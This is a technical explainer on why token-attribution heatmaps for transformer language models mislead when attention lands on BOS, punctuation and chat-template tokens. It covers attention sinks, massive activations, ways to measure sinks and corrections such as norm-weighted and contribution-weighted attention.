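# Why attribution methods fail when evidence is spread out or routed through formatting tokens

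## What token attribution claims and how transformers move information

Token attribution explains a language model's output by scoring how much each token, or piece of the input, contributed to it. Software usually displays the scores as a heatmap, with the darkest shading on the words that contributed most. Engineers use these maps to debug wrong answers and to look for bias, such as whether a model that sorts job applications relies on the applicant's first name. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) defines the task narrowly as giving each input position one score for a single prediction. The score has a plus or minus sign if the method separates tokens that pushed the prediction up from tokens that pushed it down.

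Tokens can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next position. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the program picks a token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. An attribution therefore explains one number, such as the logit of "Paris" after the question "What is the capital of France?" Most people would expect "France" and "capital" to get high attribution scores.

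That expectation assumes that the words themselves produced the output. A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, computes with internal vectors, one for each token position. Most problems with attribution arise because, from the first layer onwards, these vectors hold more than the word they started from.

### The residual stream and the attention head

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, its embedding: hundreds of numbers in a small model, up to tens of thousands in a large one. A stack of layers then works on these vectors. Each layer adds its result to what is already there, so the vector at any position is the original embedding plus everything that the layers so far have written. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat this running sum, the residual stream, as a communication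 channel. Whatever one layer writes stays available to all later layers unless one of them actively deletes it. For position $i$ and layer $l$:

$$x_i^{l} = x_i^{l-1} + \text{Attn}_i^{l} + \text{MLP}_i^{l}$$

Only attention moves information from one position to another, as *A Mechanistic Analysis of In-Context Learning and Out-of-Context Hallucination* (2026) explains. The MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network, and the normalisation step, which keeps the numbers in range, both work on one position at a time. So if the word "France" affects what the model writes six tokens later, attention must have carried information forward from that word.

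An attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of one head at position $i$ as a weighted sum over the positions it can see:

$$\text{head}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_V W_O$$

Here $x_j$ is the residual stream at position $j$ as the layer receives it. The learned matrix $W_V$ turns it into a value vector, $W_O$ projects the result back into the residual stream, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight. The weights come from comparing a query vector $q_i = x_i W_Q$ with a key vector $k_j = x_j W_K$ and passing the results through a softmax, where $d$ is the number of dimensions in the head:

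$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

A head's attention weights at each position are all positive and sum to one. The head must therefore distribute its full weight across positions even when none of them holds useful information.

Attention maps show the weight $a_{ij}$ but not the value vector it multiplies. A weight of 0.9 on a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.09, while a weight of 0.1 on a value vector of length 5 adds one of length 0.5. Elhage and colleagues stress that where a head attends and what it moves from there are separable computations with separate matrices, so we can't infer from a large weight alone the size or content of what arrives.

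The limit $j \le i$ in the sum is the causal mask, which stops each position from reading later ones in models that generate text. The state at position $t$ therefore depends only on tokens 1 to $t$. For example, the state above "France" contains no information about the question mark after it. A token that always comes first can read only itself, so its state is the same in every prompt and contains no information about the text that follows. Only the last position can draw on the whole prompt, and the model computes the next token from the state there, as *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) notes in its summary of the architecture.

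### Where the formatting tokens sit

Many of the tokens in a prompt are formatting tokens, which structure the text but have little meaning of their own. They include ordinary characters, such as commas, full stops and newlines, as well as special tokens reserved in the model's vocabulary. Many models place a beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token before all other input. BERT, a 2018 Google model that appears in much of the older research, puts a classification token at the start and a separator between segments.

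Chat models add a further layer. Underneath the interface, a conversation is still one sequence of tokens, and a chat template supplies the fixed tokens that mark whose turn it is. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* shows two models built from the same Mistral-7B base that use quite different markers, and warns that the wrong ones make such models drastically worse. Meta's *Llama 3.1* gives a complete prompt for the question about France. It runs in this order:

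1. the BOS token
2. a system header, which consists of an opening marker, the word "system" and a closing marker
3. the system message, which holds two dates and the line "You are a helpful assistant"
4. an end-of-turn token
5. a user header, built the same way
6. the question
7. a second end-of-turn token
8. an assistant header, after which the model starts to write

The template puts twelve markers and role words, not counting newlines, around a six-word question. It also puts a header between the question and the reply. A chat model therefore predicts the first word of every reply from the state at a formatting token. If that word is "Paris", at least one attention head must already have moved evidence about France to a position whose own token has nothing to do with France.

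Hugging Face's guide lists Llama as a model with no special tokens before the reply. This probably describes an older version, since Meta's format for Llama 3.1 includes them. Anyone interpreting a heatmap should first print the full prompt for the exact model in use.

### Four ways to score a token

Attention-based methods take the least computation because they read the weights $a_{ij}$ directly. One version averages the weights at the last position over all heads. Attention rollout (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) combines the weights of successive layers to trace attribution back to the input. It treats each layer as half attention and half pass-through, an assumption that was badly off for the models of its day. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) measured vector lengths and found that other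 positions contributed an average of 18.8% of an attention block's output in BERT-base, with individual cases ranging from 1.3% to 61.3%. An estimate from the raw attention weights would have been 97.1%.

Attention scores also face a deeper objection. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that when a text has appreciably more tokens than a head has dimensions (64 in BERT), infinitely many sets of weights generally give exactly the same output. A few hundred vectors in a 64-dimensional space cannot all be linearly independent, so weight can shift among them without changing the sum. Almost any modern prompt is long enough for this to happen.

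Gradient-based methods ask how fast the output $f$ would change if someone nudged the embedding of token $i$ by a tiny amount. The length of that gradient measures sensitivity, and multiplying the gradient by the embedding gives an estimate of contribution. The trouble is saturation. When the model is already nearly certain, small nudges change nothing, and a token that was essential to the answer can score close to zero. Integrated gradients, a 2017 method by Sundararajan and colleagues, gets around this by starting from a baseline input $\tilde{x}$, often all zeros, and adding up the gradients along the straight line from there to the real input:

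$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - \tilde{x}_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \nabla_{x_i} f\big(\tilde{x} + \alpha (x - \tilde{x})\big)\, d\alpha$$

The scores of all tokens then sum to $f(x) - f(\tilde{x})$, the difference between the real output and the baseline output. Each token's share of this total still depends on the baseline and the path.

Perturbation-based methods change the input and measure how the output changes. The simplest is the leave-one-out score, $f(x) - f(x_{-i})$, where $x_{-i}$ is the prompt without token $i$. Occlusion masks a token or a longer span. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) describes ReAgent as replacing tokens with plausible alternatives. SHAP tests many combinations of present and absent tokens and divides credit among them with a rule from game theory. Unlike the other families, these methods intervene on the model's input, but a prompt with missing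 tokens may look like nothing in the training data, and part of the measured change may be a reaction to the gap. When the prompt states the same fact twice, a token can also have influence even though removing it changes nothing, contrary to the usual inference that Ferrando and colleagues give.

The remaining family, relevance propagation, works backwards from the output score. At each layer, fixed rules split the score among that layer's inputs, and the total stays constant down to the tokens. The rules differ between variants, and someone has to choose them.

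Families of attribution methods often contradict each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Sarpong and Commey say the methods disagree because each makes assumptions. Each method defines, usually implicitly, what it means for a token to be absent and what the real input is compared with. The attributions also depend on which output is explained. An explanation of the logit for "Paris" mixes the reasons for naming a city at all with the reasons for naming Paris, whereas an explanation of the difference between the logits for "Paris" and "Lyon" isolates the reasons for choosing Paris over Lyon.

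So a heatmap needs an external test, and the usual standard is faithfulness, which is how well the explanation predicts the effect on the output of changing the model or its input. In a deletion test, the experimenter removes the highest-scoring tokens and checks that the output drops. The result depends on whether the experimenter masks the tokens or replaces them, so scores from different set-ups are not comparable. Ferrando and colleagues cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that, in realistic settings, two popular methods, SHAP and integrated gradients, can be unreliable for predicting how a model would behave on a changed input.

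### Which token mattered, and which position was read

A heatmap can show either of two things on the same row of words. The first is how the output depends on the input, such as whether it would have been different if "France" had been "Spain". Editing the prompt tests this. The second is which position's state the later layers read on the way to the answer. Testing this means leaving the prompt alone and intervening on a state, either by ablation, which removes or neutralises it, or by activation patching, which replaces it with the state from a different prompt.

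The two answers would be the same if each position held only its own token. Brunner and colleagues measured how far BERT departs from this. They ran 408 examples (21,723 tokens) through the model and measured how sensitive each internal vector was to each input token, as a share of its total sensitivity to all of them. The median share from a position's own token was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% by layer 6, and 10.7% after the last of the twelve layers. A position's own token was always the largest single contributor in the first three layers, but in the last two, some other token contributed more at 30% of positions.

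These figures come from BERT, an older model that has no causal mask and does not generate text, and a gradient share is only one way to measure mixing. Kobayashi and colleagues used vector lengths instead and found much less mixing per block. The results differ partly because Brunner and colleagues counted all the mixing accumulated since the input. If each of twelve blocks kept 81% of what it received, about 8% of the input would remain. This estimate is rough, since vector lengths do not simply multiply across blocks, but it makes a final share near 10% unsurprising.

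Newer work found a similar pattern in models that generate text. In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) matched the internal states of Google's Gemma-2-2B to the nearest vocabulary entries. In one sample text, the states in layers 0 to 6 mostly matched their own tokens, while those in layers 21 to 26 mostly matched the next token or a close equivalent. For example, the vector above the word "chord" was decoded as "into", the next word. Over 1,000 text samples, the switch happened around layer 17, and Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B showed a similar switch at other depths. A late-layer attribution score for "chord" therefore applies to the model's prediction of the next word.

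States also store information about neighbouring tokens, which later heads use. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Quill" and, a page later, "Ada" again. An early head has written into the state at "Quill" that the preceding token was "Ada". At the second "Ada", a later head uses that record to attend to "Quill" and copy it forward. Elhage and colleagues call the later kind of head an induction head. Its attention map highlights only "Quill", although the match also depended on the first "Ada". In *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, Kim (2026) ablated the three heads that attend most strongly to the preceding token in a small 12-layer transformer. This raised the model's loss by 0.300 nats (a unit of prediction error) on words it could have copied in this way, compared with 0.018 when control heads were ablated. A probe, a small classifier trained on the internal states, could still recover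 the preceding token fairly well at layer 10 of the same model, but much less well at layer 12.

Finding information in a state does not show that the model used it there. Brunner and colleagues recovered 93% of input tokens from BERT's last layer with a simple linear map, although by that layer the median token contributed only about a tenth of the vector at its own position. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) goes further for current architectures, proving that different prompts give different internal states and presenting an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text from them. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the main theorem concerns the state at the last position alone. If that one vector already determines the whole prompt, it carries information about the prompt whether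 or not the model uses it, so only an intervention can show which part of the vector the output depended on.

This mechanism can cause attribution to fail in three ways. First, a token can receive attention without supplying content. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama and other widely used models, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of attention heads, although a BOS token in that position holds no information about the prompt. Second, evidence can move to a carrier token, whose state holds information from earlier tokens. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) cites a 2023 finding by Gurnee and Tegmark that the state at a full stop contains a summary of the preceding sentence, so a head can get information about the sentence from the full stop. Third, evidence can be spread out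 or repeated until no single token seems to matter. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) compared its method with others on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and every other method got sharply worse on film reviews, where many words share the sentiment.

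## Finding the tokens that absorb attention without adding content

An attention sink is a token that receives a large share of attention almost regardless of what the text is about. The sink is usually the first token, but commas, full stops, newlines and chat-template markers can also become sinks. Su and colleagues, who reviewed more than 200 studies, define a sink as a token that has a large attention weight but contributes little to the meaning or the task. An attention map shows only the weight, so finding a sink requires at least one more measurement.

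### The sink score

The sink score of a position is the average attention it receives. Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks*, average over the positions that are able to attend to it. In a single head, the score of position $k$ in a text of $T$ tokens, counted from zero, is:

$$s_k = \frac{a_{k,k} + a_{k+1,k} + \cdots + a_{T-1,k}}{T-k}$$

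*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (Sok, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) divides by $T$ instead. For the first token, both versions give the same score. For a comma halfway through the text, dividing by $T$ halves the score, because half of the positions come before the comma and cannot attend to it. Dividing by $T-k$ is therefore better for finding later sinks.

A head that spread its attention evenly would give the first token an average score of about 0.07 in a 64-token text and under 0.01 in a 1,000-token text. Many real heads give it far more. Sok and colleagues track groups of heads whose scores for the first token average above 0.6 and above 0.8, and these scores fall the least as the text gets longer. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) found that 93.7% of heads in Llama-3.1-8B and 87.5% in Mistral-7B give the first token more than 30% of their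 attention. A heatmap that averages attention over all of Llama's heads must therefore give the first token at least 28%.

Su and colleagues also describe a threshold test, which flags a token if its total incoming attention is more than some large multiple of the average token's, for example 1,000 times. With that multiple, the test can't flag any token in a prompt of 1,000 tokens or fewer. Each of the $L$ positions in a prompt distributes exactly one unit of attention, so the average token receives one unit and no token can receive more than $L$.

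### Why heads attend to an empty token

The induction head that copied "Quill" after the second "Ada" finds no earlier match at most positions in a text, but the softmax still makes its attention weights sum to one. If it spread those weights over ordinary words, it would add an average of irrelevant value vectors to the residual stream. Training instead favours putting most of the weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero. With 95% of its weight there, the head adds almost nothing. This is the "no-op" (no operation) account of attention sinks, and it implies that models with another way to switch a head off, such as gated attention, need sinks less.

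An attention sink that adds little content needs a short value vector and a key that scores high against almost any query. If 1,000 other tokens all have a score of zero before the softmax, the sink needs a score of 9.1 to take 90% of the attention. With 10,000 other tokens, it needs 11.4. Sink keys are short, so these high scores come from their direction. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (Yoo, Jang and Chung, 2026) reports this pattern in Qwen2.5-Omni, a model that takes video, audio and text. The sinks' keys and values were much shorter than those of other tokens, but their keys were closely aligned with the queries.

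Peng and colleagues traced how the first position acquires these properties in Llama models. It can attend only to itself, so its attention output is a single undiluted value vector. Every other position receives an average, and an average of vectors that point in different directions is shorter than the vectors themselves. In their simplified model, all value vectors have length 1 and lie at the same angle to a shared axis, with cosine $\alpha$. The expected squared length of the output $c$ is then

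$$\mathbb{E}\,\|c\|^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2$$

where $p_i$ are the attention weights. The sum equals 1 when all the weight is on one position and shrinks as the weight spreads. Measured lengths after the first attention layer of Llama-3.1-8B fit this pattern: 0.87 at position 0, 0.66 at position 8 and 0.59 at position 64.

The difference looks small, but the MLPs in the first two blocks (a block is one attention layer plus its MLP) respond to it by writing a huge vector in a nearly fixed direction to the first position. Yoo and colleagues call this a massive activation if one coordinate of the state exceeds 100 in absolute value and is more than 1,000 times the median in its layer.

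A massive activation shrinks the rest of a state to almost nothing, because the normalisation step before each attention layer and each MLP rescales every state to a standard size. If an MLP adds a vector of length 500 to a state whose content has length 5, the content is about 1% of what later heads receive. Those heads then compute nearly the same key and value for the first position, whichever token is there.

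A sink doesn't need a BOS token. Peng and colleagues note that Qwen and Pythia models have sinks at the first position even though they don't use one. When BOS was removed from Llama-3.1-8B, the first-position states from 1,024 texts still converged on one direction after two blocks. If a prompt to a model without BOS begins with "France", an attention map will highlight "France" whether or not the answer depends on it.

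The same vectors distort other analyses. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2026) proves that massive activations compress the set of states in a layer. One vector is so long that the whole set looks almost one-dimensional. The paper's experiments cover models from 410 million to 120 billion parameters. Analyses that average states over a prompt, or look for their main directions of variation, should therefore leave out the first position.

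### Over-mixing, and what happens without BOS

The no-op account explains how a sink helps a single head, while Barbero and colleagues (2025) explain how sinks help the whole network. Every attention layer mixes information across positions. After dozens of layers, over-mixing could make the states so similar that the model can no longer tell them apart, and a small change to one word would spread to every position. A head that puts most of its weight on BOS mixes very little, so sinks slow this process. The two accounts are compatible, since both depend on the sink's short value vector. If the over-mixing account is right, though, deeper models and longer texts should need stronger sinks, because they allow more mixing.

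Removing BOS at inference is an obvious test. Sok and colleagues cite Barbero and colleagues' finding that models trained with a BOS token perform substantially worse without it. Peng and colleagues repeated the test and examined each layer separately. In the table, "sink rate" is the percentage of heads that give the first position more than 30% of their attention, and loss is in nats.

| Model | Sink rate with BOS | Sink rate without BOS | Without BOS, third layer onwards | Loss with BOS | Loss without BOS |
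|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93.7 | 89.4 | 95.4 | 2.66 | 2.79 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 90.3 | 79.5 | 90.9 | 3.22 | 3.32 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 87.5 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 2.44 | 2.39 |

In the Llama models, the sink re-forms on the first ordinary token within two layers, though loss still rises. Mistral's sink almost disappears, and its predictions improve slightly. Peng and colleagues attribute the difference to Mistral's sliding window, which limits how far back each position can attend. The window moved past BOS during training, so Mistral's sink came to depend on the BOS embedding rather than on the first position.

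Mistral's result counts against the view that models need their sinks. It doesn't refute Barbero and colleagues, though, because the texts were at most 64 tokens long, which leaves little to over-mix. The Llama results bear more directly on attribution. Deleting BOS changes the model's predictions, so a leave-one-out test will give BOS a score even though the token contains nothing from the prompt.

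### Why a first-position BOS token cannot hold the prompt

At position 0 the causal mask leaves a single term in the softmax:

$$a_{00} = \frac{\exp(q_0 \cdot k_0/\sqrt{d})}{\exp(q_0 \cdot k_0/\sqrt{d})} = 1, \qquad \text{head}_0 = x_0 W_V W_O$$

The attention output at BOS therefore depends only on the state at BOS, and the MLP and normalisation add nothing from other positions. So if the state at BOS is the same for every prompt before a layer, it is also the same after that layer. The state starts as the fixed embedding of BOS, so by induction it is the same for every prompt at every layer.

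Each head thus has one fixed value vector $v_0$ for BOS, and BOS adds $a_{i0}\,v_0 W_O$ at position $i$. The prompt changes the size of this contribution through $a_{i0}$, but not its direction. If a head puts 60% of its attention on BOS, that may show how far the head was switched off at that position, but it can't mean that 60% of the evidence came from BOS.

The argument applies to any fixed sequence of tokens at the start of a prompt. In Llama 3.1's format, every conversation begins with BOS and the system header, so their states are constant too. The assistant header at the end of the prompt consists of similar markers, but it can attend to the entire conversation. In BERT, which has no causal mask, even the first token can attend to the whole text.

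Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026), in *BOS Summary*, measured how constant the state is. They ran prompts from an image-question benchmark through two Qwen vision-language models and computed the dispersion of the BOS state, which is its average distance from its own mean divided by the length of that mean:

$$D = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \|x_{i,0} - \bar{x}_0\|}{\|\bar{x}_0\|}$$

The state was nearly the same for every input, as the derivation requires. Qwen models have no BOS token, so "BOS" here presumably means the chat-template marker that opens every prompt, and the argument applies equally to that marker.

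They then lifted the causal mask at one layer for the BOS position alone, so that BOS could attend to the whole prompt while the model processed it. The dispersion rose to the level of an ordinary token in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and above it in Qwen3-VL-8B. To test whether the BOS state now identified its own prompt, they compared it with the average state of the other tokens in each of 500 prompts. It matched the right prompt up to 68% of the time in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 97% in Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.2% by chance.

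Attention to BOS fell in all five combinations of model and input type tested, by 2 percentage points in Llama-3.1-8B and by 52 in Qwen3-VL. It moved to content tokens, mostly image tokens in the Gemma models and almost entirely the question and instructions in Qwen3-VL. This fits the no-op account well, because a content token is a worse place to put unneeded attention.

Accuracy improved on average, but not on every test. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 60.9% over four text benchmarks, compared with 57.3% for the best competing method, and Qwen3-VL averaged 78.6% over four image benchmarks, compared with 77.3%. Plain prompting still beat the edited Llama on a conversational question-answering test, 51.6 to 48.7. Llama had the smallest shift in attention but the larger gain in accuracy, so freeing attention from the sink can't fully explain the improvement.

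Yoo and colleagues also lifted the mask for sink tokens in Qwen2.5-Omni, with much weaker effects. The sink's head outputs barely changed, and accuracy on one benchmark rose only from 70.9% to 71.1%. They started at the layer where the sink first appears. By then a massive activation may already dominate the sink's state, so anything attention adds would be tiny in comparison. Zhu and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each model and benchmark, which may explain why their edit had a larger effect.

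### Separators and sinks that appear later

None of this applies to a comma in the middle of a text. A token at position 40 can attend to 40 earlier tokens, so its state depends on them. Later layers might attend to it because it absorbs attention without adding content, or because it holds information they use. An attention map looks the same in both cases.

Some later tokens behave much like BOS. Wong and colleagues found that the 11th token of a prompt to Llama-2-7B-Chat acted as a sink alongside the first, as did two chat-template tokens directly after BOS in DeepSeek-14B. They call these primary sinks because they form at the same layer as the BOS sink and last as long.

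Other tokens become sinks only partway through the network. Wong and colleagues call these secondary sinks. In one long piece of mathematical reasoning by DeepSeek-14B, the tokens at positions 1,120, 2,768 and 9,530 had ordinary states, keys and values up to layer 22. The MLP in that layer then turned their states towards the BOS direction and made them far longer, while their keys and values became short. The states of future sinks were already forming a separate cluster by layer 19. Some secondary sinks lasted two layers and others as many as 22. Sinks lasted longer and drew more attention when the MLP wrote a longer vector. Secondary sinks appeared around the depth where attention to BOS was weakest, so they may compensate for the weaker attention.

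Wong and colleagues fed the same kind of reasoning text to 11 model families. They found secondary sinks in the Qwen2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families and in QwQ, but not in CodeLlama and several others. The sinks were weak or absent in small base models and clearer after training on large amounts of mathematics. The change at layer 22 matters most for anyone producing attributions on long reasoning, because a newline can be an ordinary token that other positions read from for 21 layers and almost empty afterwards. A map from a single layer, or an average over all layers, therefore describes it badly.

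"Almost empty" is also a matter of degree. Wong and colleagues classify a token as a sink when the cosine similarity between its state and the BOS state exceeds 0.95. A state just above this threshold can have a component perpendicular to the BOS direction that is 31% as long as the state itself, and this component could carry information about earlier text.

### Whether sinks are inert

If sink heads are inactive, removing them should not reduce accuracy. Sok and colleagues removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. Removing heads that attend strongly to BOS, most of which are in the deeper layers, made almost no difference. Removing heads that attend weakly to BOS had more varied effects, and in some cases accuracy clearly fell. When they removed the 12.5% of heads that attend most strongly to BOS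 together, average accuracy on eight multiple-choice benchmarks fell only from 64.8% to 64.1% in Gemma-3-4B and from 64.9% to 64.3% in Qwen3-4B.

Performance dropped more on other tasks. The same cut lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 86.1% to 31.7% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that the model solves in several written steps. Gemma-3-12B's score fell only from 71.5% to 66.7%. In Llama-3.1-8B, a 25% cut raised perplexity (a measure of prediction error) from 7.7 to 20.6.

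One likely reason is that Sok and colleagues computed the sink scores on MMLU, just before the model gave its answer. A head that is idle at that point can still be active in the middle of a calculation, so a sink score from one task is weak evidence that the head is idle in another.

Yoo and colleagues found no reliable link between a head's sink score and its redundancy, even on a single benchmark. In Qwen2.5-Omni, removing one head with a sink score of 0.76 raised accuracy on a test of audio and video hallucination by 1.4%, while removing another with a score of 0.78 lowered it by 3.9%. They argue that a sink's value vector is short but not zero, and that because most positions attend to the sink, it acts as a shared bias, adding nearly the same vector everywhere.

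Their other main experiment is harder to interpret. They set the single largest coordinate of the sink's key to zero, which removed most of the attention to the sink. Accuracy fell from 65.8% to 61.3% on one video benchmark and from 54.1% to 48.6% on another. Yoo and colleagues conclude that sink keys carry functional information. But the no-op and over-mixing accounts predict the same drop, because the freed attention has to go to tokens the head would otherwise have given little attention. A cleaner test would leave the attention weights alone and set only the sink's value vector to zero, so that heads stay switched off and only the bias disappears.

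They come closer to isolating the bias by rotating the head outputs of other tokens towards the sink's value direction. Scores on the three parts of the hallucination test rose by 0.3 to 0.7 points. The gains are small but suggest that the direction has some use. Such a bias is compatible with the causal-mask argument, since a constant vector can affect every prediction without containing anything from the prompt.

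Sinks later in the text may do more than add a constant. *Attention Sinks and Outlier Features* (Zhang, Khan and Papyan, 2025) proposes a mechanism called "catch, tag, release". In this mechanism, a mid-text sink catches the attention of the tokens after it, and its value vector adds the same small tag to each of them. The tagged tokens return to the residual stream, where a deeper layer can identify the group by its tag.

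They prove that a two-layer attention model can solve a simple task this way. The input is a list of numbers containing a separator, and the output is the average of the numbers after the separator. In the first layer, each number after the separator puts nearly all its attention on the separator and receives the tag. In the second layer, the last position attends equally to all the tagged numbers and only to them. For the list 4, 10, separator, 2, 6, the answer is 4. Moving the separator one place to the left changes the answer to 6. The separator has a numerical value of zero and adds nothing to the average, but an explanation that discarded it as an empty sink would leave out how the model selects which numbers to average.

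The evidence from real models is suggestive but not decisive. In Phi-3 Medium, Zhang and colleagues found a head with two sinks, and the tokens clustered according to which of the two they had attended to. A similar grouping was visible many layers later. They also found that models benefited less from worked examples in the prompt when compressed with methods that lose some sinks than with methods that preserve them, but the methods that lose sinks may have damaged much else too. The revised version, *Attention Sinks* (2025), reports that probes can read meaningful properties from the tags, such as whether a statement is true. That alone does not show that the model uses the tag. Still, the tag comes through a token that looks empty, so researchers need to test whether punctuation holds content rather than assume it doesn't.

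Zhang and colleagues suggest that the older no-op and bias accounts correctly describe the first token, and that their own proposal, tagging, describes sinks that depend on the prompt. The causal mask supports this division because it prevents BOS from attending to later tokens. BOS can therefore only tag every prompt with the same vector, while a full stop can tag a sentence with a vector that depends on that sentence.

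### Checking a suspicious token

Three measurements distinguish most of these cases. All require access to the model's internal states, and they should use the kind of text the attribution is meant to explain, because heads that are idle on one task can be active on another.

1. **Attention share.** Compute the sink score in each head and layer, dividing by the number of positions that can attend to the token. Compare it with the score that evenly spread attention would give in a text of that length.
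2. **Value norm.** In the heads that attend to the token most, compare the length of its value vector after the output projection, $v_j W_O$, with that of the median token. Multiplying this length by the attention weight gives norm-weighted attention, a common correction.
3. **Variation across prompts.** Keep the token and its position fixed, change the text before it, and compute the dispersion of its state. Do the same for its value vectors. A massive activation makes the whole state look constant, but if $W_V$ discards most of that direction, the little that remains may differ a good deal from prompt to prompt.

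| Attention | Value vector | Variation across prompts | Likely role |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Short | None | Outlet for unneeded attention, such as BOS |
| High | Ordinary length | None | Constant bias, with no evidence from the prompt |
| High | Short | Some | Later sink, which may pass on a tag |
| High | Ordinary length | Some | Possible carrier token |

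## Correcting attention scores for these tokens

When the highest attention scores fall on BOS, separators and full stops, an engineer can weight each score by what the token's value vector adds, fit the scores to measured effects, or replace attention with another method. The case for replacing it goes back to a dispute in 2019, before most of the corrections existed.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

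In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested BiLSTMs, recurrent networks that read a text in both directions, with a single attention layer. The attention weights agreed only weakly with other measures of importance. On IMDB film reviews, their mean rank correlation was about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leave-one-out scores. In one negative review, Jain and Wallace could move the attention from "waste" to words such as "was" without changing the prediction, so they argued that the original weights could not show which word was responsible.

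Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights one text at a time instead of training a model that would produce them. They gave various weights to a simpler model that saw each word in isolation. On IMDB, this model's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) was 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with uniform weights, and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend elsewhere. They concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on whether people want a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a reader, or a faithful one.

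The two papers disagreed less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted the weak correlations and also trained models with different attention and nearly the same predictions. Both papers studied recurrent networks, so neither result transfers directly to a transformer with dozens of attention layers and a sink in most heads.

*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) recommends that anyone who wants faithful scores for input tokens use methods designed for that, such as gradients. This is reasonable advice when accuracy matters more than compute. But attention scores take less compute, and most corrections try to keep that advantage.

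### Weighting attention by length

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed norm-weighted attention, which scores position $j$ by the length of what the head actually adds from it:

$$\|a_{ij}\, f(x_j)\| = a_{ij}\,\|f(x_j)\|, \qquad f(x_j) = (x_j W_V + b_V)\,W_O$$

Here $f(x_j)$ is the value vector after the output projection, and $b_V$ is a bias that some models lack.

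In a test of BERT-base on 992 Wikipedia passages, the classification token, the separator, commas and full stops looked very important by attention weight, but their contributions were generally small when measured by the length of the weighted vectors. This was because the tokens that received the most attention tended to have short vectors. The rank correlation between attention weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, −0.34 for the classification token, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for all other tokens.

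These figures fit the no-op account well for the separator but are less conclusive for punctuation. With a correlation of −0.25, many commas could receive a lot of attention and still have vectors of ordinary length. The correction therefore lowers the typical comma's score, but some commas may still score high.

Rarer words also had longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weights hardly varied with word frequency (0.06). Using vector length therefore helps to remove "the" and "of" from a map, but it may also downplay a common word such as "not", which can decide an answer. In a German–English translation model, vector lengths matched corresponding words more accurately than attention weights did, judged against pairs that people had marked.

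Here is a constructed example, with invented numbers, of a single head at the last position of a prompt:

| Token | Attention | Vector length | Product | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 0.85 | 0.1 | 0.085 | 15% |
| "hates" | 0.10 | 4 | 0.4 | 68% |
| comma | 0.05 | 2 | 0.1 | 17% |

BOS drops from first place to last, "hates" comes out on top, and the comma's share more than triples.

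The constructed head makes the correction look more effective than it often is, because its BOS vector is unusually short. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) measured five models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families and found that the sink's value vector was typically between 5% and 30% as long as the median one in the same head. If the median length in the constructed head were 3, the BOS vector would be between 0.15 and 0.9 long and its corrected share would be between 20% and 60%, so BOS can still be the darkest token on a length-corrected map.

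### Adding direction

Scores based on vector length ignore direction. Without BOS, the example gives "hates" a score of 0.4 and the comma 0.1, whichever way their vectors point. If the vectors point the same way, their sum has length 0.5 and the comma supplies 20% of it. If they point in opposite directions, the sum has length 0.3. "Hates" then supplies 133% of it and the comma −33%, because the comma cancels part of what "hates" adds.

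Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, correct for this by measuring how far each weighted vector points along the output $o_i$:

$$c_{ij} = \frac{\langle o_i,\; a_{ij} f(x_j)\rangle}{\|o_i\|^2} = a_{ij}\,\frac{\|f(x_j)\|}{\|o_i\|}\,\cos\big(o_i, f(x_j)\big)$$

The scores sum to one, and a negative score means the token worked against the output. In the recommended version, $o_i$ is the combined output of all heads in the layer, so a head that adds almost nothing to that output has almost no effect on the scores.

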